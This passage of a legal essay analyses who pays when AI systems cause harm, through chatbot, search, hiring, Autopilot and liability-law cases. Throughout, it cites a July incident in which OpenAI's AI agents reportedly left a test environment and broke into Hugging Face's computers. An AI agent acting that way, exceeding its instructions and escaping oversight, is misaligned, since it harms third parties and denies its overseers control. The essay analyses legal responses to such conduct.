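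A developer has a more promising defence when a person makes a mistake later in the chain. The software company could argue that the nurse's approval, rather than the system's decision, caused the delay. A court would probably ask whether a mistake like the nurse's was to be expected at 72 seconds per referral.

### Companies that blame the chatbot, or its readers

The best-known case is a small dispute over an airline fare. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It suggested that Moffatt could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduced fare after the journey. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* reports that the chatbot also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought a ticket, flew and asked for the difference, which Air Canada refused to pay.

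In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation to a customer, Moffatt. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists the five findings this required: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, what it told him through its chatbot was untrue or misleading, it was negligent in saying it, Moffatt relied on it, and he lost money as a result. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of C$650.88. Air Canada paid, and the case is over.

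Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, identifies this passage as one of the two most important.

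The decision shows that a judge is likely to have little patience with a company that denies responsibility for its software, but it is a weak precedent and does not bind any court. In a message to fellow lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially. The finding of carelessness rested on very little evidence about how Air Canada had built or checked the chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

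Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. Two years later, Google tried a similar defence in a German case with much higher stakes.

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above its search results. For certain searches, they associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps, apparently because the system had confused the publishers with other companies. None of the sources linked in the summaries made that connection. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich granted the publishers a temporary injunction against most of the false claims. The ruling became widely known in June through reports such as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

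German courts usually treat a search engine as an indirect infringer, which is liable for other people's statements only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains why the Munich court treated Google as a direct infringer, which is a stricter category. An AI overview is a new text that contains assertions not found in its sources, so the court treated those assertions as Google's own. Courts had not imposed a general duty on search engines to check their results, because the internet would be unusable without search engines, but the Munich judges thought people could manage without AI overviews.

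Google told the court that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a reader can understand the overview without following any link, and that newspaper publishers are already liable for teasers even if nobody reads the full article. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone regarded it as unreliable. The Decoder also notes a practical reason to hold Google liable. The publishers who sued Google couldn't sue the linked websites, because those websites had never said anything false about them.

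The ruling was not final, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. Other German courts have reached similar conclusions on different grounds, and one of those cases may go to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system produces. That fairly summarizes the lower courts' position, but the Federal Court of Justice has not ruled yet.

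The publishers obtained an order to stop, which was easier to get than damages because they did not have to show that Google had been careless. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is seeking damages over a Google AI summary that falsely described him as a sex offender.

### Companies further from the decision

Air Canada and Google spoke to the public through their own websites. Two American cases test whether existing law also covers companies that supply AI systems to others or let users direct the conversation.

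Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

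Judge Rita Lin let the main claims against Workday proceed in July 2024. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Lin held that Workday could be one if employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. She saw no good reason to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people, since doing so could severely weaken the discrimination laws. Because the potential agent was Workday, a company, she did not need to decide whether an algorithm could be one. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40 across the country. The case has not reached a verdict, so nobody has yet established that the software discriminated.

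The second case began with the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had ties to the company. Her claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The defendants argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech.

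In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product liability claims to continue where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google. The settlement left no judgment on whether the companies had been negligent or the app defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. In August 2026 Axios counted a dozen lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, so other judges will probably have to decide the same questions.

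### A driver who was not watching

A jury reached a verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*. One evening in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign and a junction at about 100 kilometres an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

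McGee admitted that he had not been looking at the road, and Tesla said this fully explained the crash. It also stressed that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Autopilot was defectively designed because it worked on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

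On 1 August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish and deter. In total, Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million. The company said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

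The jury did not accept that a careless driver breaks the chain of causation, which matters for every system whose maker expects a person to supervise it. The case also shows how hard evidence can be to get. Tesla had told the claimants that it could not find some of the crash data, and they hired an expert who recovered it from the car's computer. The verdict came more than six years after the crash. A family without lawyers willing to work for that long would have got much less from existing law, and possibly nothing from Tesla.

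### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred by statute the kind of defence that the tribunal rejected in Air Canada's case. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, Rutherford (2026) cites the statute when discussing the July break-in and warns that any organisation whose AI agents can reach outside networks may already have a legal problem.

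The statute removes only one defence. A claimant alleging negligence still has to prove a duty, a lack of reasonable care, causation and loss. The defendant keeps its other defences and may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Under AB 316, a company can still present much of the old excuse as an argument about foreseeability. OpenAI could not tell a California court that it is not liable because its agents acted on their own, but it could bring evidence that no reasonable company would have expected them to leave the test environment. The statute is most useful against a careless company that hopes the word "autonomous" will confuse a jury. It does not help someone who was injured even though everyone took reasonable care.

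### Who would pay for the missed referral

Under existing law, the clinic is the party most likely to pay the €1,000,000. The patient could argue that the clinic was careless to allow 72 seconds per referral, and it could also be vicariously liable for any carelessness by the nurse. The clinic would normally be insured, and might try to recover part of the money from the software company. The software company would argue that the nurse was there to check. Air Canada and Google both lost with a version of this argument, but their readers were members of the public. Checking is the nurse's job, so the software company has a better case. The Tesla verdict suggests that the company could still be liable if its design made careless checking likely. If a court found that the clinic, the nurse and the company had all acted reasonably and that the software had no defect, the patient would get nothing.

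### Agents that go beyond their instructions

None of these cases involved an AI agent that did something its users and developers had not asked for. Air Canada's chatbot was meant to answer questions about fares, Google's system to summarise websites and Workday's to screen applicants, and each allegedly did its job badly. Autopilot was steering, as intended, and Character.AI's chatbots were conversing. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a claim for harm from an agent that went outside its instructions. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, but that agent was doing what its users wanted, and an appeals court soon paused the order.

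Not all of the judges' reasons apply to escaped agents. An agent inside Hugging Face's computers is not part of OpenAI's website. The Munich court stressed that Google alone influenced the algorithms, and a company whose agents have escaped will say that it had lost that influence. The obvious reply is that the company had control when it decided to run the test. The English court reasoned the same way about the unattended horses.

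Schneier's comparison with employees could even help the company that deployed the agent. An employer is usually not liable for harm an employee causes on what English judges have called a "frolic" of their own, such as hitting someone while using the company van to visit a friend in another town. If an agent counts as a kind of employee, the company can argue that breaking into another firm was not part of the agent's job. Courts have become stricter with employers on this point and might reject that argument, but claimants would probably still do better to call the agent a tool or a dangerous thing that the company failed to control.

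The two suits against OpenAI may not settle how negligence applies. Neither asks for damages, so neither plaintiff has to prove what a victim seeking compensation would. Cohen and colleagues point out that the problem of intent also leaves open whether the main American hacking law applies to a company whose agent acted without instruction.

Existing law has a good record against companies that blame their software, but few of the successes rest on negligence. Moffatt won on that ground, but only a few hundred dollars were at stake. Garcia's negligence claim ended in a settlement, while the Munich publishers, Mobley and the Benavides family relied mainly on other rules, which did not require them to show that a company had failed to take reasonable care. A victim of a runaway agent who could rely only on negligence would be asking a court to go further than courts have so far. The old cases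 about lamps and horses give the court good reasons to do so, provided that the victim can find out what the company knew.

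## The view that developers should pay without proof of fault

A legislature could make developers strictly liable for the harm their AI systems cause. Victims, who rarely know what happened inside an AI lab, would then not have to prove fault, the hardest part of a negligence claim. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) recommends strict liability as a way to move risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI. There is also an economic argument for it that does not depend on whether developers deserve to pay.

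### The economic case

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor who later became a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and accident prevention. Preventing every accident would cost too much, since it would mean giving up cars, for example. Calabresi wanted the loss to fall on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, he suggested that judges ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The judge would not have to work out what the right precaution was.

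For a large AI model, the party best placed to prevent harm is often the developer, which chose the training data, ran the tests and can change the model for every customer at once. But it may be the deployer, such as a clinic, since only the clinic can give its nurses more time per referral.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. His *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) shows that strict liability and negligence can lead to the same care but different amounts of activity. Suppose a developer offers an AI system for a use that has a 3% chance of causing €1,000,000 of harm, which is an expected harm of €30,000. Extra testing would cost €15,000 and lower the chance to 1%. The testing is worth its price because it reduces the expected harm by €20,000.

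The developer will pay for the testing under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a court would find it at fault if it skipped the testing, and it would expect to pay €30,000 in damages. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the same €30,000 without the testing but only €25,000 with it, including €10,000 for the expected harm that remains after testing. Under negligence, the people harmed would bear that €10,000 if the developer had done the testing.

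| Rule | Developer spends on testing | Developer expects to pay in damages | Victims expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | €15,000 | €0 | €10,000 |
| Strict liability | €15,000 | €10,000 | €0 |

Suppose the use is worth only €8,000 to the developer after testing costs. Under negligence, the developer goes ahead and gains €8,000, while victims lose €10,000 on average. Under strict liability, it would have to compensate the victims and would lose €2,000, so it does not go ahead. Learned Hand's formula would not stop the developer, because it only tests whether a precaution was worth taking, and the developer already did the testing. A judge could in theory ask whether the developer should have offered the use at all, but judges rarely do.

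In practice, strict liability may also lead to better care. A victim can win a negligence claim only by identifying a precaution the developer should have taken, but a developer that pays for every accident has a reason to look for precautions no outsider has thought of. With AI, this could matter more than strict liability's effect on how much activity developers undertake, since many of the most useful precautions are still research problems.

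Shavell also found a limit to the argument. Victims often influence accidents too, and those who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid risky situations. None of the usual liability rules gives both sides the right incentive to limit their activity. This matters less when the victim is a hospital patient or a bystander to a cyberattack, who can do little about the risk, than when the victim is a business that decides how to use an AI system.

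The example also assumes that the developer receives the whole benefit of the use. If other people gained €5,000 from it without paying, the total benefit would be €13,000, which is more than the €10,000 of expected harm. The use should go ahead, but a strictly liable developer would still stop it. Critics who fear that strict liability will slow innovation are right about cases like this. The clinic's system might be such a case, because its developer would pay for the urgent referrals it missed, with no reduction for the ones it caught that nurses working alone would have missed. The developer could charge the clinic more for a system that reduces its mistakes, but it could not charge everyone who benefits from a scientific discovery. A government that wanted to encourage such uses could subsidise them and still make the developer pay for accidents.

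Some policymakers favor the opposite approach. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosures about their safety practices. Immunity could make companies more open, because they would no longer fear giving evidence to future claimants. But victims would bear all of the remaining loss, and companies would have little financial reason to take precautions that the auditors did not ask about.

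### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product liability, one of two established forms of strict liability, requires a defect, which American courts generally classify as a manufacturing mistake, a bad design or a missing warning. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so the complaint will usually be about its design. Most American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is quite close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. If nobody knew how to build a safer model, the victim may well lose.

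Liability for an abnormally dangerous activity requires no defect. The rule goes back to an English case of 1868, in which the House of Lords held a mill owner liable after water from his new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, now treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting is the usual example.

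In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI. Nobody knows how to ensure that such a system will pursue only the goals its developer intended, so a serious risk remains even after the developer has taken every precaution a court could reasonably demand. Negligence claims tend to be about particular omissions, such as a skipped test. Weil is more concerned with larger decisions that judges seldom second-guess, such as whether to release a model that nobody fully understands or wait for safety research to catch up. A strictly liable developer would have to consider what those decisions might cost. Weil would add punitive damages for risks of harm too large for any company to pay for afterwards.

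Much of this is Shavell's argument about activity applied to the riskiest models. It is unclear whether existing law allows it. A developer would argue that AI is in common use because millions of people use it. A claimant could answer that very few companies train the largest models, just as few firms carry out blasting even though many people live in the buildings it makes way for. The requirement of physical harm is harder for a claimant to overcome. The agents in the July break-in, for example, accessed data but hurt nobody. Many American courts also consider how valuable an activity is to the community, which gives some support to Calo's prediction that they will not impose strict liability on AI makers.

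An American appeals court raised a further difficulty in 1990, when it held that the shipper of a toxic chemical was not strictly liable for a leak from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling can prevent such leaks, so negligence law is adequate, and that strict liability is for accidents that care cannot prevent. His reasoning makes the July break-in harder to use as an argument for strict liability, because the more convincing the list of warnings that OpenAI missed, the more the case looks like one for negligence. Weil's proposal would make a bigger difference after an accident at a lab that had taken every proper precaution.

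### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union has chosen product liability. Its rules date from 1985 and, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, are meant to strike a fair balance between consumers and producers. Directive 2024/2853 replaces them, but only for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

The 1985 directive did not mention software, and lawyers argued for decades about whether it was a product. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. The clinic's supplier could therefore no longer avoid product liability by arguing that it sold a service. Information is still not a product, which may lead to disputes over a chatbot whose only fault is a false answer.

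A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, whether it meets cybersecurity requirements and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The maker of Matthias's learning lift could not avoid liability by arguing that the lift learned the dangerous behaviour after the sale.

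The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. A supplier that builds a product on another company's model can be jointly liable with that company if the model was the defective part. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer. If the product comes from outside the EU, the injured person can claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and sometimes from the firm that stored and shipped it.

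The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. With many AI systems, this would be almost impossible if the developer kept the records to itself, so the directive lets courts order disclosure once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If a company refuses to hand over the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

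Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They must presume that a known defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, especially because the technology is complicated, they need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

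A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless its own later software update, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety, caused the defect. The most important defence for AI developers is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

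The defence partly answers the complaint that developers cannot foresee every use. Liability does little to make a company guard against a danger nobody could have imagined. But the test under the directive is what science could have discovered, so a company that failed to look gets no protection. A developer that runs its system on its own servers also has to keep up with new research, because the system stays under its control. An unpredictable result does not necessarily break the chain of causation either. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes the common assumption that it does.

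Only human beings can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, damage to the defective product itself, and financial loss that does not result from a covered kind of damage. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim either. Hugging Face could not have used the directive to claim compensation from OpenAI, and a job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system could not use it to claim compensation for the rejection.

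### Who would pay for the missed referral

The patient suffered an injury, so the directive would cover the claim if the software company released its system after 9 December 2026. If the system was defective, the company would have to pay the whole €1,000,000 even if the nurse was careless too, because another person's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Proving the defect would be difficult, because one missed referral does not show that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect, particularly if it makes fewer mistakes than nurses do. The patient's lawyers would ask for the error rates and for any tests the company ran on similar referrals. If the system was as safe as people are entitled to expect, the company would pay nothing under the directive, though it would still pay under a rule like the one in Shavell's example, which requires no defect.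 Weil's proposal would probably not help the patient, since few people would call sorting referrals abnormally dangerous.

### The liability rules that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who have to bring fault-based claims. It would not have made developers strictly liable. Botero Arcila explains in *AI Liability in Europe* that people harmed by high-risk AI systems could have requested evidence from the provider, and that courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the damage unless the defendant disproved it. The proposal applied to users as well as manufacturers and covered violations of fundamental rights. It would have helped the rejected job applicant, who has no claim under the product liability directive.

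It might not have helped the clinic's patient, though. Under the preamble, no special rules were needed where an AI system only gave advice and a person made the decision, and the clinic's supplier could argue that the nurse had decided. Botero Arcila finds the proposal's treatment of people who work with AI systems contradictory and suggests covering every case where a person works with an AI system, whatever the person's role.

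The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. The July break-in revived the argument, and on 22 October 2026 the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it in the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. She wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI, going further than the 2022 proposal. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. Parts of that act are not yet in force.

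The centre-right is somewhat divided. Interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, names the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, considers the AI Act sufficient. Her view is at least defensible on prevention, since the Commission can now demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and fine them. But the act does not give an injured person a right to damages. Parliament cannot propose a new directive itself, so supporters of one still have to persuade the Commission.

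### The American proposals

American proposals differ more widely, and some would reach harm that the EU's directive leaves out. None of the four below is law.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the victim must show | Harm covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect | Injury, death, damage to property, finances or reputation, and mental distress | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and apparently still in committee |
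| CLAIM Act | Developers of AI agents | The draft aims to make claims by third parties easier | Harm caused by the agents | Discussion draft released on 7 October 2026 |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Developers of the most powerful models | That the model caused the harm | Catastrophes only | Model bill for state legislatures, July 2026 |
| Frontier AI Products Liability Act | Mainly developers of the most powerful models | A defect | Whatever the state's product liability law covers | Model bill for state legislatures, July 2026 |

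The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat every AI system as a product. A victim could sue over careless design, poor warnings or a broken promise about the product. A developer would also be liable if its system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that the victim cannot reach.

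The bill does not define a defective condition. A claim for negligent design usually requires a reasonable alternative design, but the bill does not specify whether the strict liability claim does too. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which tends to take the manufacturer's side, questions what would count as a defect in software. It also objects that breaking a safety rule would automatically make a product defective, whereas the EU's directive only creates a presumption of defectiveness. Both objections are reasonable. If judges also required an alternative design for strict liability, the claim would differ much less from negligence.

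The bill takes a middle position on unforeseen uses. Developers would be liable for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen, and the bill counts unexpected skills that appear in a system as part of its design. A set of proposals for a single national AI standard, summarised by The Fulcrum, would instead excuse developers whenever a third party misuses their tools. That would be simple to apply, but a developer could then save money by leaving out safeguards against obvious misuse. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends a duty to test for emerging capabilities, including the ability to act as an agent. A company could not then defend itself by saying it was surprised by a capability that a proper test would have revealed.

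The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* confirms that the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm had happened earlier. The National Law Review says this may raise problems of fairness and due process. Liability for past conduct can compensate people, but it comes too late to make anyone more careful. Durbin's case for the bill, in a statement in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Senator Hawley's office, is mostly about future conduct. He expects lawsuits to force companies to develop their products "with safety in mind".

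The AI LEAD Act does not fit the July break-in well. The bill's strict liability rule applies to a product that was defective when the developer sold or distributed it, but OpenAI was testing a model it had not released. Product liability is designed for things people buy, and a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it. The bill also lets individuals and attorneys general sue, but does not clearly extend that right to a company such as Hugging Face.

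Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, addresses agents more directly. On 7 October 2026, she released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the aim as making it easier to claim damages. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Murphy's narrower bill on hacking would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable, with civil and criminal penalties.

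The Future of Life Institute has written one model bill for each form of strict liability. The product bill, described in its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would classify the most powerful general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The threshold is about 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which few companies reach. In deciding whether a model was defective, courts would consider testing, security and the means of human control. The institute justifies holding developers liable on the grounds that smaller companies further down the chain have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

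The other bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes without any proof of a defect. It calls the activity "ultra-hazardous", an older term for abnormally dangerous. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm may come from one event or build up over twelve months. Deployers, end users and universities would be exempt.

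The institute gives several reasons for dropping the requirement of fault. Its doubt that the largest companies will take reasonable care is one of the weaker ones, because negligence law already makes them liable if they don't. Its argument that serious risks remain even with safeguards in place, which Weil also makes, is stronger. Evidence is also hard to get, though the EU's disclosure rules suggest that a legislature could make this easier without removing the need to show a defect.

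The threshold for catastrophes is a compromise that addresses much of the worry about innovation, since a company would not face strict liability for every wrong answer or failed booking. But it is odd for the law to call an activity ultra-hazardous only after it has killed 100 people. If 90 people died, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect, although the company had taken the same risk. The July break-in would probably fall well below the threshold.

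The bill would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. For five years after release, the developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model or by versions others made from it. The developer cannot monitor those people, recall the model or charge each of them for the risk. It may earn nothing from the release, while researchers and small companies get most of the benefit. Strict liability could therefore stop releases that would do more good than harm. But the decision to release a dangerous model is also more serious when the model cannot be recalled. LawAI would adjust developers' duties according to whether a harm can be contained and remedied, which seems a sensible way to treat open-weight models.

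The EU's directive is more lenient here, exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software. If the clinic's supplier had used a free model written by volunteers, the patient could claim against the supplier but not the volunteers. An AI company that releases open weights to attract paying customers might find it harder to show that it acted outside a commercial activity.

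If a state adopted either of the institute's bills, federal law might override it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes that draft as a move towards product liability, and notes that it would override certain state AI rules while allowing others that give more protection. Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

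## The view that deployers and users should answer for the systems they use

A developer cannot give the clinic's nurses more time to check the system's decisions, even if it pays for every accident. The clinic chose to use the system for referrals, decided how closely to check its decisions, saves money by using it and can switch it off at any time. Employers answer for their staff for much the same reasons. A deployer is also easier to find than a developer, because the patient knows which clinic received the referral but may never have heard of the company that wrote the software.

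### How employers and principals become liable

Courts decide vicarious liability in three steps. They first ask whether the person was an employee or in a similar position. Someone who hires a plumbing firm is not normally liable for the plumber's driving, because the firm runs its own business. They then ask whether the person committed a wrong, usually by being careless. Finally, they ask whether the wrong was closely connected with the job. If the answer to all three is yes, the employer has to pay even if it chose, trained and supervised the person well.

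Agency law covers people who agree to act for, and under the control of, someone else, called the principal. It mostly determines which contracts bind the principal. A hotel clerk has actual authority to take bookings if the hotel has told the clerk to. The clerk has apparent authority if the hotel has led guests to believe this, for example by putting the clerk behind its front desk. The hotel then has to honour a booking even if it had privately told the clerk to stop selling rooms. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to similarly ask whether the company or individual that deployed an AI agent authorised what it did.

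Software does not fit either body of law. A legal agent has to agree to act for the principal, and a program cannot agree to anything. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law, published in 2006, treats programs as tools of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

The second step is the obstacle to vicarious liability, because only a legal person can commit a wrong. An American appeals court reached the same conclusion when a man sued Draco, a police dog that had bitten him, for negligence. The court dismissed the claim against the dog because, under Georgia law, "only a person may be held liable for breaching a legal duty" (quoted by the legal blog Overlawyered).

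Courts already hold employers liable for workers who cannot themselves be sued, so a new rule allowing this would not help much. In 1928 New York's highest court let a woman sue her husband's employer for an injury her husband had carelessly caused her while he was working, although the law barred her from suing him. The husband's carelessness was still a wrong for which his employer could answer, but when a machine causes an injury, there may be no such wrong.

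A company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing people with software, and Schneier objects to that incentive. At the Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July break-in, they would read like a criminal indictment containing a confession (Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

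### Treating the machine as if it could do wrong

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts judge AI systems by objective standards, which look at conduct rather than state of mind. The standard might be reasonable care, strict liability or a presumption that whoever acts intends the foreseeable results. If a system's conduct fell short, the people and companies that design, deploy and use it would be liable, not the system itself. In their view, replacing a person with a program should not lower the duty of care that these people and companies owe.

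To use invented figures, suppose the clinic's nurses working alone miss 20 urgent referrals in every 10,000, and 10 of those mistakes are careless. As their employer, the clinic pays for those 10. The AI system working alone misses only 8, but a careful nurse would have caught 5 of them. If courts judge the system by the standard for a nurse, the clinic pays for 5. If they hold that a machine cannot be careless, and the clinic was careful in choosing and running the system, it pays for none. The clinic has a reason to switch to this system under either rule, but under the second it would also have a reason to switch to a system that misses more referrals than the nurses do.

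It is harder to decide what counts as reasonable conduct for a machine. AI systems make some mistakes that no competent person would make and avoid others that people often make. A court that always used a human standard would punish strange mistakes more than familiar ones, even if the strange ones were rarer. If it compared the system with other AI systems instead, it might excuse a mistake just because every system on the market made it.

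Objective standards would help most where liability now depends on what somebody knew. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A chatbot does not know things in the required sense, so the people behind it might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin reply that the rule exists to stop fear of lawsuits from keeping people out of public debate, and a program has no such fear. The argument is convincing for chatbots but less so for a journalist who publishes a chatbot's draft, because that fear could still deter the journalist.

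Presuming intent is much riskier in a criminal court. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not consider charges for these hacks under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. The privacy and cybersecurity lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks that AI companies can no longer plausibly deny knowledge, because their agents have now done this several times. But a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that it is enough for a company to know that its agents sometimes break into computers, even if it did not know that they would break into Hugging Face's. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose instead that courts weigh several factors to decide when AI conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal rule. A court could then presume intent for defamation but not for hacking.

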